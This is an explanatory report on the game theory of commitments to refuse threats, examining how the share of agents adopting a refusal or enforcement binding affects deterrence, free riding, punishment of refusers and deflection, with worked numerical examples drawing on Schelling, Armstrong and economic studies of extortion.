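# How the Strength of a Commitment Depends on How Many Agents Adopt It

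## What is a binding, and what does joining one involve?

In game theory, a commitment is a step by which an agent gives up some of its own later options, or attaches a penalty to them, in the hope of gaining from how others respond once they know. For example, a union's leaders may stir up their members over a wage claim until the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted less. A government may negotiate under a law that it has no time to change.

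The basic theory concerns two parties, but many commitments are open to a whole population. One shop that refuses to pay a protection racket may get its windows broken and change nothing. If every shop on the street refuses, the racket may have no business left. Both the effect of such a commitment and the burden on the agent that makes it depend on how many others have made it.

### Giving up options on purpose

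*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic account. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer merely swears that he will not pay more than $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his refusal is no longer a bluff. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale will accept that price.

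The trick fails if the seller does not know of the bet, because the buyer has then bound himself for no benefit. It also fails if the buyer can be released from the bet. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and that bets with many people would make this much harder, since the seller would have to bring all of them into the negotiation.

A binding is an example of what Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, called a strategic move. Such a move influences another person's choice by changing what that person expects one to do. In a payoff table, it usually amounts to lowering some of one's own payoffs, visibly and irreversibly. Surprisingly, this can help the player who does it, as in a very small game from *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007). One player picks a row and the other a column, and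 the row player's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top is better for the row player whatever the column player does. The column player therefore expects Top and picks Left, and the row player gets 1. If the row player can commit to Bottom, and the column player knows it, the column player's best reply is Right and the row player gets 2. The column player would like to commit to Left. If both commit and neither convinces the other, they play Bottom and Left, and both get nothing.

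### Refusal and enforcement

A *binding* is a policy that an agent commits itself to follow later, even when following it is then costly.

A *refusal binding* is a binding never to comply with a certain kind of threat or demand. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Frightening the driver won't get the door open, so a robber who has read the sign has no reason to threaten him. The time lock on a bank vault works the same way.

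An *enforcement binding* is a binding to penalize whoever breaks a certain rule. An everyday example, again from Schelling, is the numbered traffic ticket that nobody can erase. If the officer writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver, the driver gains nothing by threatening him.

Enforcement is conditional on what someone else does, which can make it stronger than a commitment to a fixed action. In another game from Harrenstein and colleagues, the column player gets 2 without any commitment and can do no better by committing to a fixed move, but gets 3 by threatening a reply that would leave both players with nothing. If the threat works, the column player never has to carry it out.

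An agent that has joined a binding is an *adopter*, and any other agent is a *non-adopter*. The *adoption share* is the fraction of the relevant population that has adopted. The effect of a binding depends largely on *identification*, the ability of others to tell adopters from non-adopters. Schelling imagines a society in which only some people belong to a cult whose members treat the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, a member can name a final price, while an outsider can only haggle. Even if the cult has only three members, they have this advantage, because they bargain one to one with people who know they are members.

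### One target, then a hundred

The same holds for a lone target of threats. A *threatener* demands 10 from it and threatens harm of 20 if it refuses. Making the threat reduces the threatener's payoff by 1, and carrying it out reduces the payoff by a further 5. The threatener's payoff is listed first.

| | Target will pay | Target has bound itself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
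| **Threatens, and harms a target that refuses** | 9, −10 | −6, −20 |

A target without a binding would rather lose 10 than 20, so it pays, and the threatener gains 9. A threatener that knows its target will refuse stands to lose 6 by making a threat, so it doesn't make one. The target keeps its 10 and never has to act on its commitment to refuse. It needs no allies, because its own policy determines whether the threat is worth making.

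Schelling writes that the time to show obstinacy is before the other side has committed itself to the threat. If the threatener has already committed, or has not heard of the target's binding, both sides end up in the bottom right cell.

The law can supply the binding. Schelling observes that a certain and severe enough penalty on paying blackmail may protect the victim, though he notes that this protection has a limit. With the numbers above, a fine of 12 would raise the victim's loss from paying 10 to 22, which is worse than the harm of 20. But the blackmailer could cut the demand to 7, and the victim would then lose only 19 by paying. The blackmailer might also offer to pay the fine himself. A fine of 20 would leave him nothing to gain either way.

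Suppose the threatener now faces 100 targets, with the same figures for each. It demands 10 from each target, and a target that refuses suffers harm of 20. The threatener loses 1 for each threat it makes and 5 for each threat it carries out. It knows how many targets have adopted a refusal binding but not which ones, so it has to threaten all of them or none. Adopters refuse and non-adopters give in.

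With no adopters, the threatener gains 900. With one adopter, it gains 9 from each of the other 99 targets and loses 6 on the adopter, for a total of 885, so it still goes ahead. The adopter loses 20 instead of 10, even though it has exactly the policy that made a lone target safe. The other 99 pay as before. One refusal lowers the threatener's gain by only 15, and the threat becomes unprofitable only once the share of targets that adopt the policy passes some level, called the *threshold share*.

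All this depends on the threatener being unable to treat the targets separately. If it can identify adopters and choose whom to threaten, it can leave an adopter alone and threaten the rest. The group then becomes 100 separate targets, and adopting alone is again enough to keep a target safe.

The example also assumes that the threatener will harm a target who refuses, even though by then doing so costs 5 and brings in nothing. For Schelling, the distinctive feature of such threats is that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, before the event or after, and so must find a way to commit itself. It usually does this through its reputation. A long series of small threats helps, because harming the first few who refuse teaches the rest what to expect. A group therefore gives the threatener an audience that a lone target does not.

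### What joining costs, and who benefits

The 20 that a refuser loses is a *contingent cost*, which adopters incur only when somebody tests the binding. They incur a *standing cost* all the time, whatever others do. A factory that has pledged to filter its smoke pays for the filters every day, and pays just as much when every other factory keeps the same pledge. Schelling similarly distinguishes promises, which are costly when they succeed, from threats, which are costly when they fail. A refusal binding is like a threat in this respect, because its adopters lose nothing if it deters everyone.

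In practice, the refuser's expected loss is slightly more than nothing. Schelling allows for some chance that a threat fails for reasons unconnected with its size, because a message went astray or one side misjudged the other. Refusal can fail for the same reasons. If a threatener who ought to stay away still makes a threat by mistake one time in fifty, the refuser loses an average of 0.4 per occasion (a fiftieth of 20), which may well be tolerable.

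*Free riding* means enjoying the benefit of a binding without joining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that tend to cause it. The benefit to each member depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably loses more by contributing than it gets back, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. In Hume's example, which the entry also reports, two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project collapses if he fails to do his part, but a thousand people can't because each looks for a pretext to leave the work to the rest. The lone target and the target among 100 differ in much the same way.

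People usually use the *prisoner's dilemma* here. Suppose each of two agents can adopt a restraint that places an ongoing burden of 3 on the agent adopting it and gives each of them a benefit of 2.

| | Other restrains itself | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrains itself** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that restrains itself gains 2 and loses 3, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay out and get 0, although each would get 1 if both restrained themselves. Even if an agent is certain that the other will restrain itself, it still does better by 1 if it stays out. In a larger population with the same figures, two agents that restrain themselves come out ahead even if nobody else joins them. Schelling calls the size of the smallest group that comes out ahead in this way *k*, and this report calls it the viable size.

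In an *assurance game*, joining is best if enough others join and worst if they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates this with a story adapted from Rousseau, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
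| **Hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. With these numbers, a hunter should hunt stag only if he thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. A hunter who doesn't know what the other will do and assumes even odds will hunt hare, so both may hunt hare even though both would rather have the stag.

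Joining a refusal binding among the 100 targets is not quite either game. A target's payoff depends on how many of the others refuse:

| | Too few others refuse | Exactly one refuser short | Enough others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopts** | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Stays out** | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Joining too early doubles a target's loss, but joining at the tipping point saves it 10. Once enough others refuse, joining makes no difference, because nobody makes threats and the binding's penalty applies only when someone does. This is close to an assurance game, except that a target confident that enough others will refuse gains nothing by joining them.

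If adopting also lowers the payoff by 1 in every column, for example because the binding must be kept visible, the adopter's row becomes −21, −1, −1. Staying out is then better in the first and last columns, so a target that expects the others to succeed has a reason to leave it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a voting game with this structure, in which each supporter of a candidate would rather stay at home unless his own vote decides the result. When victory takes more than one vote, the game has two equilibria. In one nobody votes, and in the other exactly as many vote as victory requires. Voters who cannot tell how many others will turn out may well all stay at home.

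Under an enforcement binding, an agent can also leave work to others by obeying the rule itself but not helping to punish those who break it, which is called *second-order free riding*. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* explains that if natural selection favours whoever does better, those who punish disappear because they carry a burden that other cooperators avoid, and the other cooperators then disappear because nobody is left to punish defectors.

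## How many must refuse before threats stop paying?

The threatener in the earlier example faces 100 targets and can't tell which of them have bound themselves to refuse. It stops making threats when it loses more from them than it gains. Let D be the demand, C what the threatener loses by making a threat, P what it loses by carrying one out, and s the share of targets that refuse. With each threat, the threatener loses C, and it then either receives D with probability 1 − s or loses a further P with probability s.

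Expected profit per threat = (1 − s)D − sP − C

This is zero when D − C equals s(D + P), so threats stop paying once

s > (D − C) / (D + P)

In the example D is 10, P is 5 and C is 1, so the threshold share is 9/15, or 60%.

The threatener can't get around this by threatening fewer targets. A random sample contains the same share of refusers on average, so the average profit per threat stays the same. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, makes this point about fraudsters, and his condition for attacking everyone is equivalent to the one above. The share of targets that yield a profit must exceed the loss on a failed attack divided by the sum of that loss and the net gain on a success. Here the threatener loses 6 on each refuser and nets 9 from each payer, so more than 6/15 of the targets, or 40%, must pay. Herley notes that if only 1% of targets are worth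 attacking, a success has to bring in 99 times the cost of an attack.

### The hundred targets again

| Targets refusing | Threatener's total if it threatens everyone | Each refuser loses | Each other target loses | All targets together lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | – | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 750 | 20 | 10 | 1,100 |
| 50 | 150 | 20 | 10 | 1,500 |
| 59 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 1,590 |
| 70 | −150, so it makes no threats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

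Below the threshold, each new adopter adds 10 to the targets' combined loss. The loss is greatest just before the threats stop, when there are 59 adopters and the threatener still makes a small profit. At 60, the threatener breaks even and might or might not make threats. With a 61st adopter, the threats stop and no one loses anything.

When 70 targets commit to refusing, the threatener leaves everyone alone, including the 30 that would have paid, because it can't tell which ones they are. The threats stop at 61 adopters, so the other nine add no further protection, but they allow up to nine to drop out without the threats starting again.

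### What moves the threshold

The 60% depends heavily on the costs. If carrying out a threat cost the threatener 20 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 30%, and if it cost nothing, the threshold would rise to 90%. If making threats were free as well, every target would have to refuse. Herley gives spam as a case close to this, since a spammer loses almost nothing on the people who ignore the message. The threshold is also high for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, Galinkin (2021) estimated that attackers would break even if only 2.5% to 4.6% of successfully attacked victims paid.

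The threatener also chooses how much to demand. A target that would suffer harm of 20 will pay 19 to avoid it, and at a demand of 19 the threshold is 18/24, or 75%. The 60% threshold therefore applies only to a threatener that keeps its demand at 10. One that can demand more can still profit when more targets refuse.

A threatener may even plan on most targets refusing. Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, consider a ransomware criminal who faces two kinds of victims and can't tell them apart. Suppose that 40 of 100 victims would pay up to 30 to recover their files and the other 60 would pay up to 10. If the criminal can collect those amounts in full, a demand of 10 brings in 1,000 from all 100 victims, and a demand of 30 brings in 1,200 from the 40 who pay. With the costs used above, carrying out the threat against the 60 who refuse costs him 300, which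 leaves 900, so he would do better to demand 10. If the costs were low enough, he would demand 30 and accept that most victims would refuse.

The 60 victims in this example have made no binding commitment and refuse because their files aren't worth the price. Someone with a good backup refuses for the same reason and loses little by it. The threatener doesn't care why a target refuses, so these targets count towards the threshold just as adopters do. If 30 of the original 100 had nothing to lose by refusing, 31 adopters would be enough to reach it.

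So far the threatener has carried out every threat that a target defied, but Schelling shows why it might prefer not to. For a threat that costs nothing to make, he derives the same condition as above, then lets the threatener announce beforehand a probability of carrying out the threat. The best probability is the lowest one that still makes the target comply. In the example, a target that loses 10 by paying and 20 if harmed will pay as long as the chance of harm is more than one half. If the threatener harms only slightly more than half of those who refuse, it loses about 2.5 per refusal on average instead of 5, and the threshold rises from 60% to about 72%.

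Surprisingly, this also makes refusing much less harmful to each adopter, even though more of them have to refuse. They now lose just over 10 on average when they refuse, hardly more than the targets that pay.

The targets do have to believe that the criminal might carry out the threat. Cartwright and colleagues find that if a victim sees no chance that the criminal will destroy the files over a low offer, the criminal can't hold out for a high ransom, because he would accept any positive offer. The best ransom he can demand then falls to zero, and he has no reason to attack.

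### From a step to a slope

The threats stop all at once in this example because there is a single threatener. The same would happen with many threateners if they all had the same costs.

Suppose instead that there are many threateners and each target meets one of them at random. The demand is still 10 and carrying out a threat still costs 5, but the cost of making a threat, C, is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across threateners. For example, some work nearby and need little effort, while others have to travel or bribe somebody. A threatener stays active as long as its C is less than 10 − 15s.

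| Share of targets refusing | Threateners still active | Average loss of a refuser | Average loss of another target | Average over all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 10 | 10 |
| One fifth | 70% | 14 | 7 | 8.4 |
| Two fifths | 40% | 8 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Three fifths | 10% | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Two thirds | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each additional 1% of targets that refuse deters another 1.5% of the threateners, so refusal does some good from the start. Among 100 targets, the first adopter's average loss rises from 10 to 19.7, but the other 99 lose 9.85 each instead of 10. Together those 99 save 14.85, more than the extra 9.7 the adopter loses. Under the step, by contrast, the first 60 adopters benefit no one.

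The adopters also become better off much sooner. When two fifths of the targets refuse, a refuser loses 8 on average, compared with the 10 that everybody lost when nobody refused. But it would lose only about half as much if it gave in while the others kept refusing, so refusers are tempted to abandon the commitment until the threats stop.

Assuming an even spread of costs simplifies the arithmetic, but real threateners may well cluster. Schelling discusses the same issue for burglars and the risk of arrest. If some burglars steal for money and the rest steal for fun, a large enough penalty stops everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. If their preferences follow a bell curve, the number deterred increases gradually with the risk. For refusal, a bell curve would give a result between the step and the even slope. The first adopters would drive off only a few threateners, those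 near the middle would drive off many, and the last would drive off few.

Car theft provides some evidence of a gradual response. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police find the car if it is stolen. Nothing on the outside shows that a car has one, so thieves can't avoid the cars that do. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, reason that any fall in thefts caused by Lojack must therefore benefit car owners in general. They found one fewer theft a year for every three units installed in central cities, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. After Lojack arrived, the rate of car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark.

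Other things may also have changed in those cities, and a Lojack owner is not refusing a demand. But a thief faces much the same problem as someone making threats, because some targets will leave him worse off (the arrest rate for stolen cars with Lojack was three times as high) and he can't tell which. An average effect of one theft prevented per three units doesn't rule out a threshold at which thefts drop sharply, though it fits better with thieves giving up at different points. Other owners benefit only if thieves don't know which cars have Lojack. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that other owners were harmed instead in Mexican states where thieves knew which Ford models had the device.

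### Refusing some of the time

A target can also decide at random whether to refuse, for example by rolling a die when threatened. It then loses less on average by keeping its commitment when someone tests it.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Under standard causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects, the second player should accept even $1, as *Ultimatum Game* explains. A proposer who expects this will offer $1. A player committed to rejecting everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but gets nothing if the proposer still offers less.

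Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory, suggested a milder rule. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for a $10 split. If the fair division is $5 each and the proposer demands $6, the other player should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects just under $5 (6 × 5/6), slightly less than a fair split would earn. The other player still gets about $3.33 on average, while strict refusal would earn nothing.

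For other unfair demands, the probability of accepting is just under 5 divided by the demand, or about 71% for a demand of $7 and 56% for $9. Yudkowsky lowers the probability slightly further as the demand increases, so that a proposer who asks for more always expects to get less. The rule takes away only what the proposer would gain by overreaching. Yudkowsky doesn't intend it as revenge, since the proposer may have made a mistake or have a different idea of what is fair.

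People already do something loosely similar. In the experiments that *Ultimatum Game* summarizes, players almost always accepted $5 and rejected offers more often the lower they were. About 85% of proposers offered at least $4.

The same reasoning applies to the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Suppose that a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if neither does they get −100 each. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 2 on average. Now one driver commits himself to going straight. If the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects

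5p − 100(1 − p)

which is equal to 2 when p is about 97.1%. A driver who swerves 97% of the time therefore holds the committed driver to 1.85, less than he would have got from the coin. The driver who follows this rule gets −3.97 on average against such an opponent. Always swerving would give him −1, and never swerving would give him −100.

A 3% chance of refusal is enough because the driver who made the threat would lose so much in a crash. The lone target from the earlier example has to refuse much more often, since its threatener loses only 5 by carrying out the threat. If the target refuses with probability q, the threatener's expected payoff is (1 − q)10 − 5q − 1, which is negative only when q is above 60%. This is the same threshold as before, except that q is now one target's probability of refusing rather than the share of a population that refuses. If a threat comes anyway, a target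 that refuses 60% of the time loses 16 on average, instead of the 20 it would lose by always refusing.

Two conditions have to hold. First, the threatener must know the odds but not the outcome. If it could see the result of the roll beforehand, it would threaten only the targets that were going to pay. Second, a refusal must be final. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game demands $9 and, if rejected, offers a fair split, which the other player accepts. The proposer gets $9 about five times in nine and $5 otherwise. That averages about $7.20, more than the $5 it would get by being fair from the start. A racketeer who can return next week is in a similar position. Refusing every later unfair offer prevents this, but it also rules out deals that both sides would want after circumstances have really changed.

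### A milder rule needs more adopters

When the threatener faces a whole population, what counts is the number of refusals it can expect. If a share a of the targets adopts the binding, each adopter refuses with probability q and everybody else pays, then s is equal to a × q. With a threshold of 60%:

| Adopters refuse with probability | Share of targets that must adopt | Average loss of an adopter under threat |
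|---|---|---|
| 100% | over 60% | 20 |
| 80% | over 75% | 18 |
| 61% | over 98% | 16.1 |
| 50% | impossible | 15 |

If all 100 targets adopt a rule of refusing half the time, the threats continue. If the rule is to refuse 61% of the time, the threats stop only when at least 99 of the targets adopt it.

Refusing only 80% of the time also doesn't reduce the total loss targets must bear to reach the threshold. Sixty targets that always refuse lose an extra 10 each while threats continue, or 600 altogether. Seventy-five targets that refuse 80% of the time lose an extra 8 each on average, which is also 600 altogether. The milder rule spreads the same loss over more targets. That could help a lot if agents are more willing to accept a small risk than a large one, but someone has to recruit the extra 15.

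A refusal probability that works in a two-party bargain can be far too low in a crowd. A lone target that refuses 61% of the time is unprofitable to threaten, but one target among 100 that does the same reduces the threatener's gain by about 9 out of 900. To choose a sensible probability, a target in the crowd would have to know how many others have adopted the binding, how often they refuse, and what the threatener's costs are. Without that information, refusing every time is the safer choice for the group because it requires the fewest adopters, though it is the hardest on each of them.

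### Threateners who don't respond to incentives

All of this assumes that threateners stop when threats are no longer profitable. Some won't, such as Schelling's burglar who steals for fun, or a threatener who acts out of hatred or has miscalculated. Against them, an adopter loses 20 instead of 10 and deters nobody.

How much this matters depends on how many threats come from people who make them whether or not they pay. Suppose 70 of the 100 targets always refuse, and one threat in ten comes from such a person. The other nine tenths disappear. An adopter now loses 2 on average and a non-adopter loses 1, whereas everybody lost 10 before anyone refused. Adopters would do worse than in a world without refusal only if such people made more than half of all threats. The objection is serious in a feud but rather weak against an ordinary protection racket, which exists to make money.

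Paying only the threateners who can't be deterred would give every threatener a reason to look undeterrable. He could send an employee with no authority to negotiate, or act as if he had lost control of his temper. If this got him paid, his stubbornness would itself be a response to incentives. The target should therefore ask whether anyone stands to gain from its giving in, and refuse if so, however inflexible the threatener appears. A driver should still swerve for a boulder that happens to roll onto the road, since swerving doesn't cause more boulders to fall, but not for one that somebody pushed because drivers swerve.

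Players in the ultimatum game seem to draw this kind of distinction, since they have less reason to refuse a low offer that the proposer did not choose. *Ultimatum Game* notes that they are far more likely to accept $2 when they know the rules prevented the proposer from offering more.

In practice, a target often can't tell what lies behind a threat. A threatener who cares about incentives may have already committed himself, guessing that his targets would give in. He is then as immovable as the man who threatens for fun, and who should back down comes to depend on who committed first. Refusing at random only some of the time at least limits the damage when his guess is wrong. Against such an opponent, a driver who swerves 97% of the time crashes in 3 encounters out of 100, compared with all 100 for a driver who never swerves.

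## When are a few refusers spared, and when are they made an example?

The threatener in the last section knew how many targets had bound themselves to refuse, but not which ones. If it can recognize these adopters and gains nothing by harming them, it leaves them alone, whether 1 or 99 of the 100 targets are adopters.

A threatener with many targets often gains something by harming a refuser, because the others are watching. Even if the refuser will never pay, harming it may serve as a warning to the rest.

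### Armstrong's prosecutor

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who writes on decision theory, set out this problem in *Blackmail, continued*. His example is American plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor piles on charges so that the accused will plead guilty to a lesser one and spare everyone a trial. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A lone target does well to refuse all blackmail and to announce this publicly, because blackmailers will then probably leave it alone.
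2. A prosecutor faces many defendants. To keep the threat of a long sentence believable, the prosecutor must occasionally try someone who rejected the offer and get such a sentence.
3. A defendant who announces that he will refuse therefore doesn't make himself immune. He offers himself as the example.
4. If every defendant refused, prosecutors would never make the threat. But some defendants will always give in.
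5. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read minds, they would all see that punishing committed refusers has no effect on what other people do, and the prosecutor would leave committed refusers alone. But people are not like this.

Armstrong concludes that even an ideal agent must apparently give in to blackmail sometimes. By "ideal" he means that the agent follows *updateless decision theory*, which recommends acting on the policy that would have been best to choose in advance. Such agents refuse blackmail because a policy of refusing deters blackmailers. In his example, they correspond to adopters and everyone else to non-adopters.

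The fourth premise is stronger than necessary, since threats can stop being worth making well before everyone refuses. The fifth is more interesting, and much of the discussion under the post is about how far it can be weakened.

One commenter proposed that the refusers set up a common defence fund and make their membership visible. Another suggested paying whichever target would lose least by refusing. One objection to the fund was that it would work only if refusers were a significant part of the population, and that 10 of them among 1,000 others would still be vulnerable. The next reply was that 10 are safe in any population if they can credibly distinguish themselves from the rest. A further reply was that the blackmailer must also be able to convince the rest that it can tell the difference. Otherwise, when it lets the refusers off, the others may think that it would let them off too.

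Whether a few refusers are spared depends partly on what people who haven't joined them would conclude. Suppose ten shops on a long street put up signs saying that they never pay the protection racket, and the racketeer leaves them alone. A shopkeeper without a sign may conclude that he can tell who will never pay and that he would still burn down her shop, so she keeps paying. Or she may conclude that he has gone soft, and stop paying. The racketeer has a reason to burn down one of the ten shops only if enough people would draw the second conclusion.

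The shopkeeper might also put up a sign of her own without meaning it. A reply to another comment in the same discussion says this is why refusers who can't reliably prove they are refusers will still face threats.

Even a sign that nobody can fake leaves the racketeer with a problem if anyone can bind themselves to refuse. Armstrong's two groups are different kinds of agents, so a payer who sees a refuser go free doesn't become a refuser. But a shopkeeper who sees ten bound neighbours living in peace may bind herself too, and the racketeer then loses her money just as if she had bluffed. He may therefore want to punish the ten to discourage others from joining them, even if he recognizes every adopter perfectly and everyone knows that he does.

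### What an example is worth

Suppose there are 10 refusers and 1,000 payers. As before, each payment is 10 and carrying out a threat costs 5, but making a threat is now free. Punishing all 10 refusers costs the threatener 50. Sparing them costs it 10 for every payer who then stops paying, whether that payer is bluffing, has joined the binding or is just taking a chance. Punishing is therefore worthwhile if sparing the 10 would lead more than 5 of the 1,000 to refuse.

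That is only half of one percent. A threatener could easily believe that a few people would misread its leniency, so ten refusers are safe only if almost nobody would follow them.

Larger groups of refusers have a much larger margin of safety. With 600 refusers and 400 others, punishment costs 3,000, so it is worthwhile only if more than 300 of the others, or three quarters, would otherwise imitate the refusers. With 700 refusers and 300 others, punishment costs 3,500. The threatener would lose only 3,000 if all the others stopped paying, so punishing all 700 is never worthwhile.

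In general, let s be the share of targets that refuse and f the fraction of the others that would stop paying if the threatener spared the refusers. With a demand D and a cost P for carrying out each threat, punishing stops being worthwhile once

s > fD / (fD + P)

| Fraction of payers who would imitate spared refusers | Share of refusers above which punishing them all doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| All | 66.7% |
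| Half | 50% |
| One in ten | 16.7% |
| One in a hundred | 2.0% |
| None | 0% |

If all the others would imitate the refusers, the formula becomes D / (D + P), the same as the last section's threshold share for threats that are free to make. Being recognizable then doesn't help the refusers. If only one in a hundred would imitate them, 21 refusers among 1,000 targets are enough.

These figures probably understate how many targets must refuse to be spared, because the threatener needn't punish every refuser. By Schelling's argument about uncertain threats, a chance of harm a little over one half is enough to make these targets pay. Harming just over half of the 700 refusers costs about 1,750, which is worth spending to keep 3,000. With this change, the figure in the top row of the table rises to 80%.

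The effect of punishment may also last. If the racketeer collects every month and one round of punishment keeps people paying for a year, each payer he keeps is worth 120. He would then spend 50 to punish the 10 refusers even if it kept only one person paying.

### Who is watching

A threatener may hope that somebody refuses. In a later post, *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets who doubt that it is serious. Suppose each pays 8 instead of 10, for a total of 160. If one refuses, the extorter spends 5 to harm it, and the other nineteen then pay in full, the extorter ends up with 185, which is 25 more than if nobody had refused.

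According to a comment under that post, a refuser is in this position if the threatener would still want to threaten someone it knew would refuse, even though it would then have to carry out the threat to its own detriment. Proving that one will never give in does not protect such a refuser.

Whether refusers are spared depends on how many threateners and targets there are. With one threatener and one target, nobody else can learn from the punishment. If many potential threateners face a single target, such as a government dealing with hostage-takers, the target has a reputation to protect, because giving in to one group invites the rest. Armstrong thinks this is why a policy of not negotiating with terrorists has served governments fairly well. With many threateners and many targets, both sides have reputations to protect, and he expects several patterns of behaviour to be stable.

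A doctor in Finland described a case of this last kind in the discussion of *Blackmail, continued*. Relatives of elderly patients often threatened him with complaints or bad press unless he moved a fairly healthy patient straight into a nursing home. He had refused, and so far had suffered only some harmless badmouthing. One doctor's experience proves little, but it makes sense that a family would not go to much trouble to punish him, because it doesn't have many other doctors to deter, the way a prosecutor has many other defendants.

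The audience must also be unable to walk away. Someone who wrecks a business deal because the other side refuses outrageous terms gets a reputation too, but future partners can deal with somebody else. Armstrong calls this brinksmanship and expects it to fail for that reason. A shopkeeper can't avoid a racketeer as easily. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that carrying out a threat can make others less cooperative and rules out later trade with the victim. Its author tentatively expects these effects to leave most threateners worse off, though perhaps not a mafia, whose members may gain respect from carrying out threats.

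Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, modeled when a threatener will punish people who can't be persuaded. One threatener meets a series of targets. A known share of them always refuse, but the threatener can't identify them in advance. The targets don't know whether the threatener is a tough type that always punishes or an ordinary type that would rather avoid the burden of punishing. Everyone sees what happened to earlier targets.

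If an ordinary threatener lets one refusal pass, it reveals that it isn't tough, and in the extortion version of the model every later target then pays nothing. It therefore has a strong reason to punish refusals as a tough threatener would, except with the last target, when there are no later targets to influence. Suppose that punishment reduces the target's payoff by 20 and the threatener's by 5, and that half of the targets always refuse. With ten targets left, including the one now refusing, an ordinary threatener is certain to punish if the targets believe there is at least a 1 in 3,000 chance, approximately, that it is tough. With two left, they must believe the chance is at least 1 in 2. Below these thresholds, it punishes only some of the time.

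A long line of targets thus makes punishment credible on very little evidence, but only if enough of them can be made to pay. With these costs, a longer line helps the threatener only if fewer than 80% of the targets always refuse. This 80% limit again matches the threshold share when the threatener demands the full 20 and threats cost nothing to make.

Dal Bó and colleagues apply the model to corrupt judges. Ian Ayres argued in 1997 that a judge who takes bribes has a reason to give harsh sentences to defendants who don't pay, since this raises what later defendants will offer. He was writing about Thomas Maloney, a judge in Cook County, Illinois, who had taken bribes and had sentenced more people to death than any other judge there. A year earlier Richard Posner, who heard an appeal by two men Maloney had sentenced to death, had written that Maloney's incentive to favour the prosecution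 didn't show that he favoured it more than he would have anyway. Ayres criticized this reasoning.

The model supports Ayres's claim about the incentive, even for a judge with few cases left, but it can't show what Maloney actually did. Ayres himself mentions that harsh sentences may also have been meant to divert suspicion from the bribes.

An example also works only if other people hear about it. *The Extortion Relationship* (2016) describes a computer simulation of 1,000 businesses and a handful of extorters. Each business that gives in pays 100 a month, and in one version each punishment costs an extorter 1,000. When only the punished business learned from its punishment, the extorters ran out of money and every business refused. When businesses also reacted to punishments nearby, and could see far enough, the same extorters could keep many of them paying.

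Some simulated extorters were fakers, who made demands but never punished anyone. They benefited from the reputation of the extorters who did punish, and ended up richer on average, so when one threatener makes an example of a refuser, other threateners can benefit too. Adopters want everyone to know about their commitment, but they don't want others to hear how they were punished for keeping it.

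### Threats that move to someone else

If the threatener spares recognizable refusers, it may turn to other targets instead, which is called *deflection*. This can't happen when the threatener is already threatening everyone for as much as it can get. But many threateners have limited time, so sparing one target frees them to threaten another.

Suppose a racketeer can visit only 50 of 100 shops and demands 10 from each. He recognizes adopters and leaves them alone, and all the others pay.

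| Adopters | Chance that another shop gets a visit | Average loss of another shop | All shops together lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 500 |
| 20 | 62.5% | 6.25 | 500 |
| 50 | 100% | 10 | 500 |
| 80 | 100% | 10 | 200 |
| 100 | – | – | 0 |

The first 50 shops to adopt the commitment protect themselves but don't reduce the total loss, because the racketeer takes the full amount from the other shops. The total falls only when more than 50 adopt it and the racketeer runs short of shops to rob.

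Joining is now attractive from the beginning, unlike when the threatener couldn't recognize adopters. The first adopter saves 5 on average and the fifty-first saves 10, so each shop that joins gives the remaining ones more reason to follow. If joining is free and open to everyone, every shop should eventually join and the racket should close. Until then, shops that can't join, perhaps because nobody would believe them, do worse and worse.

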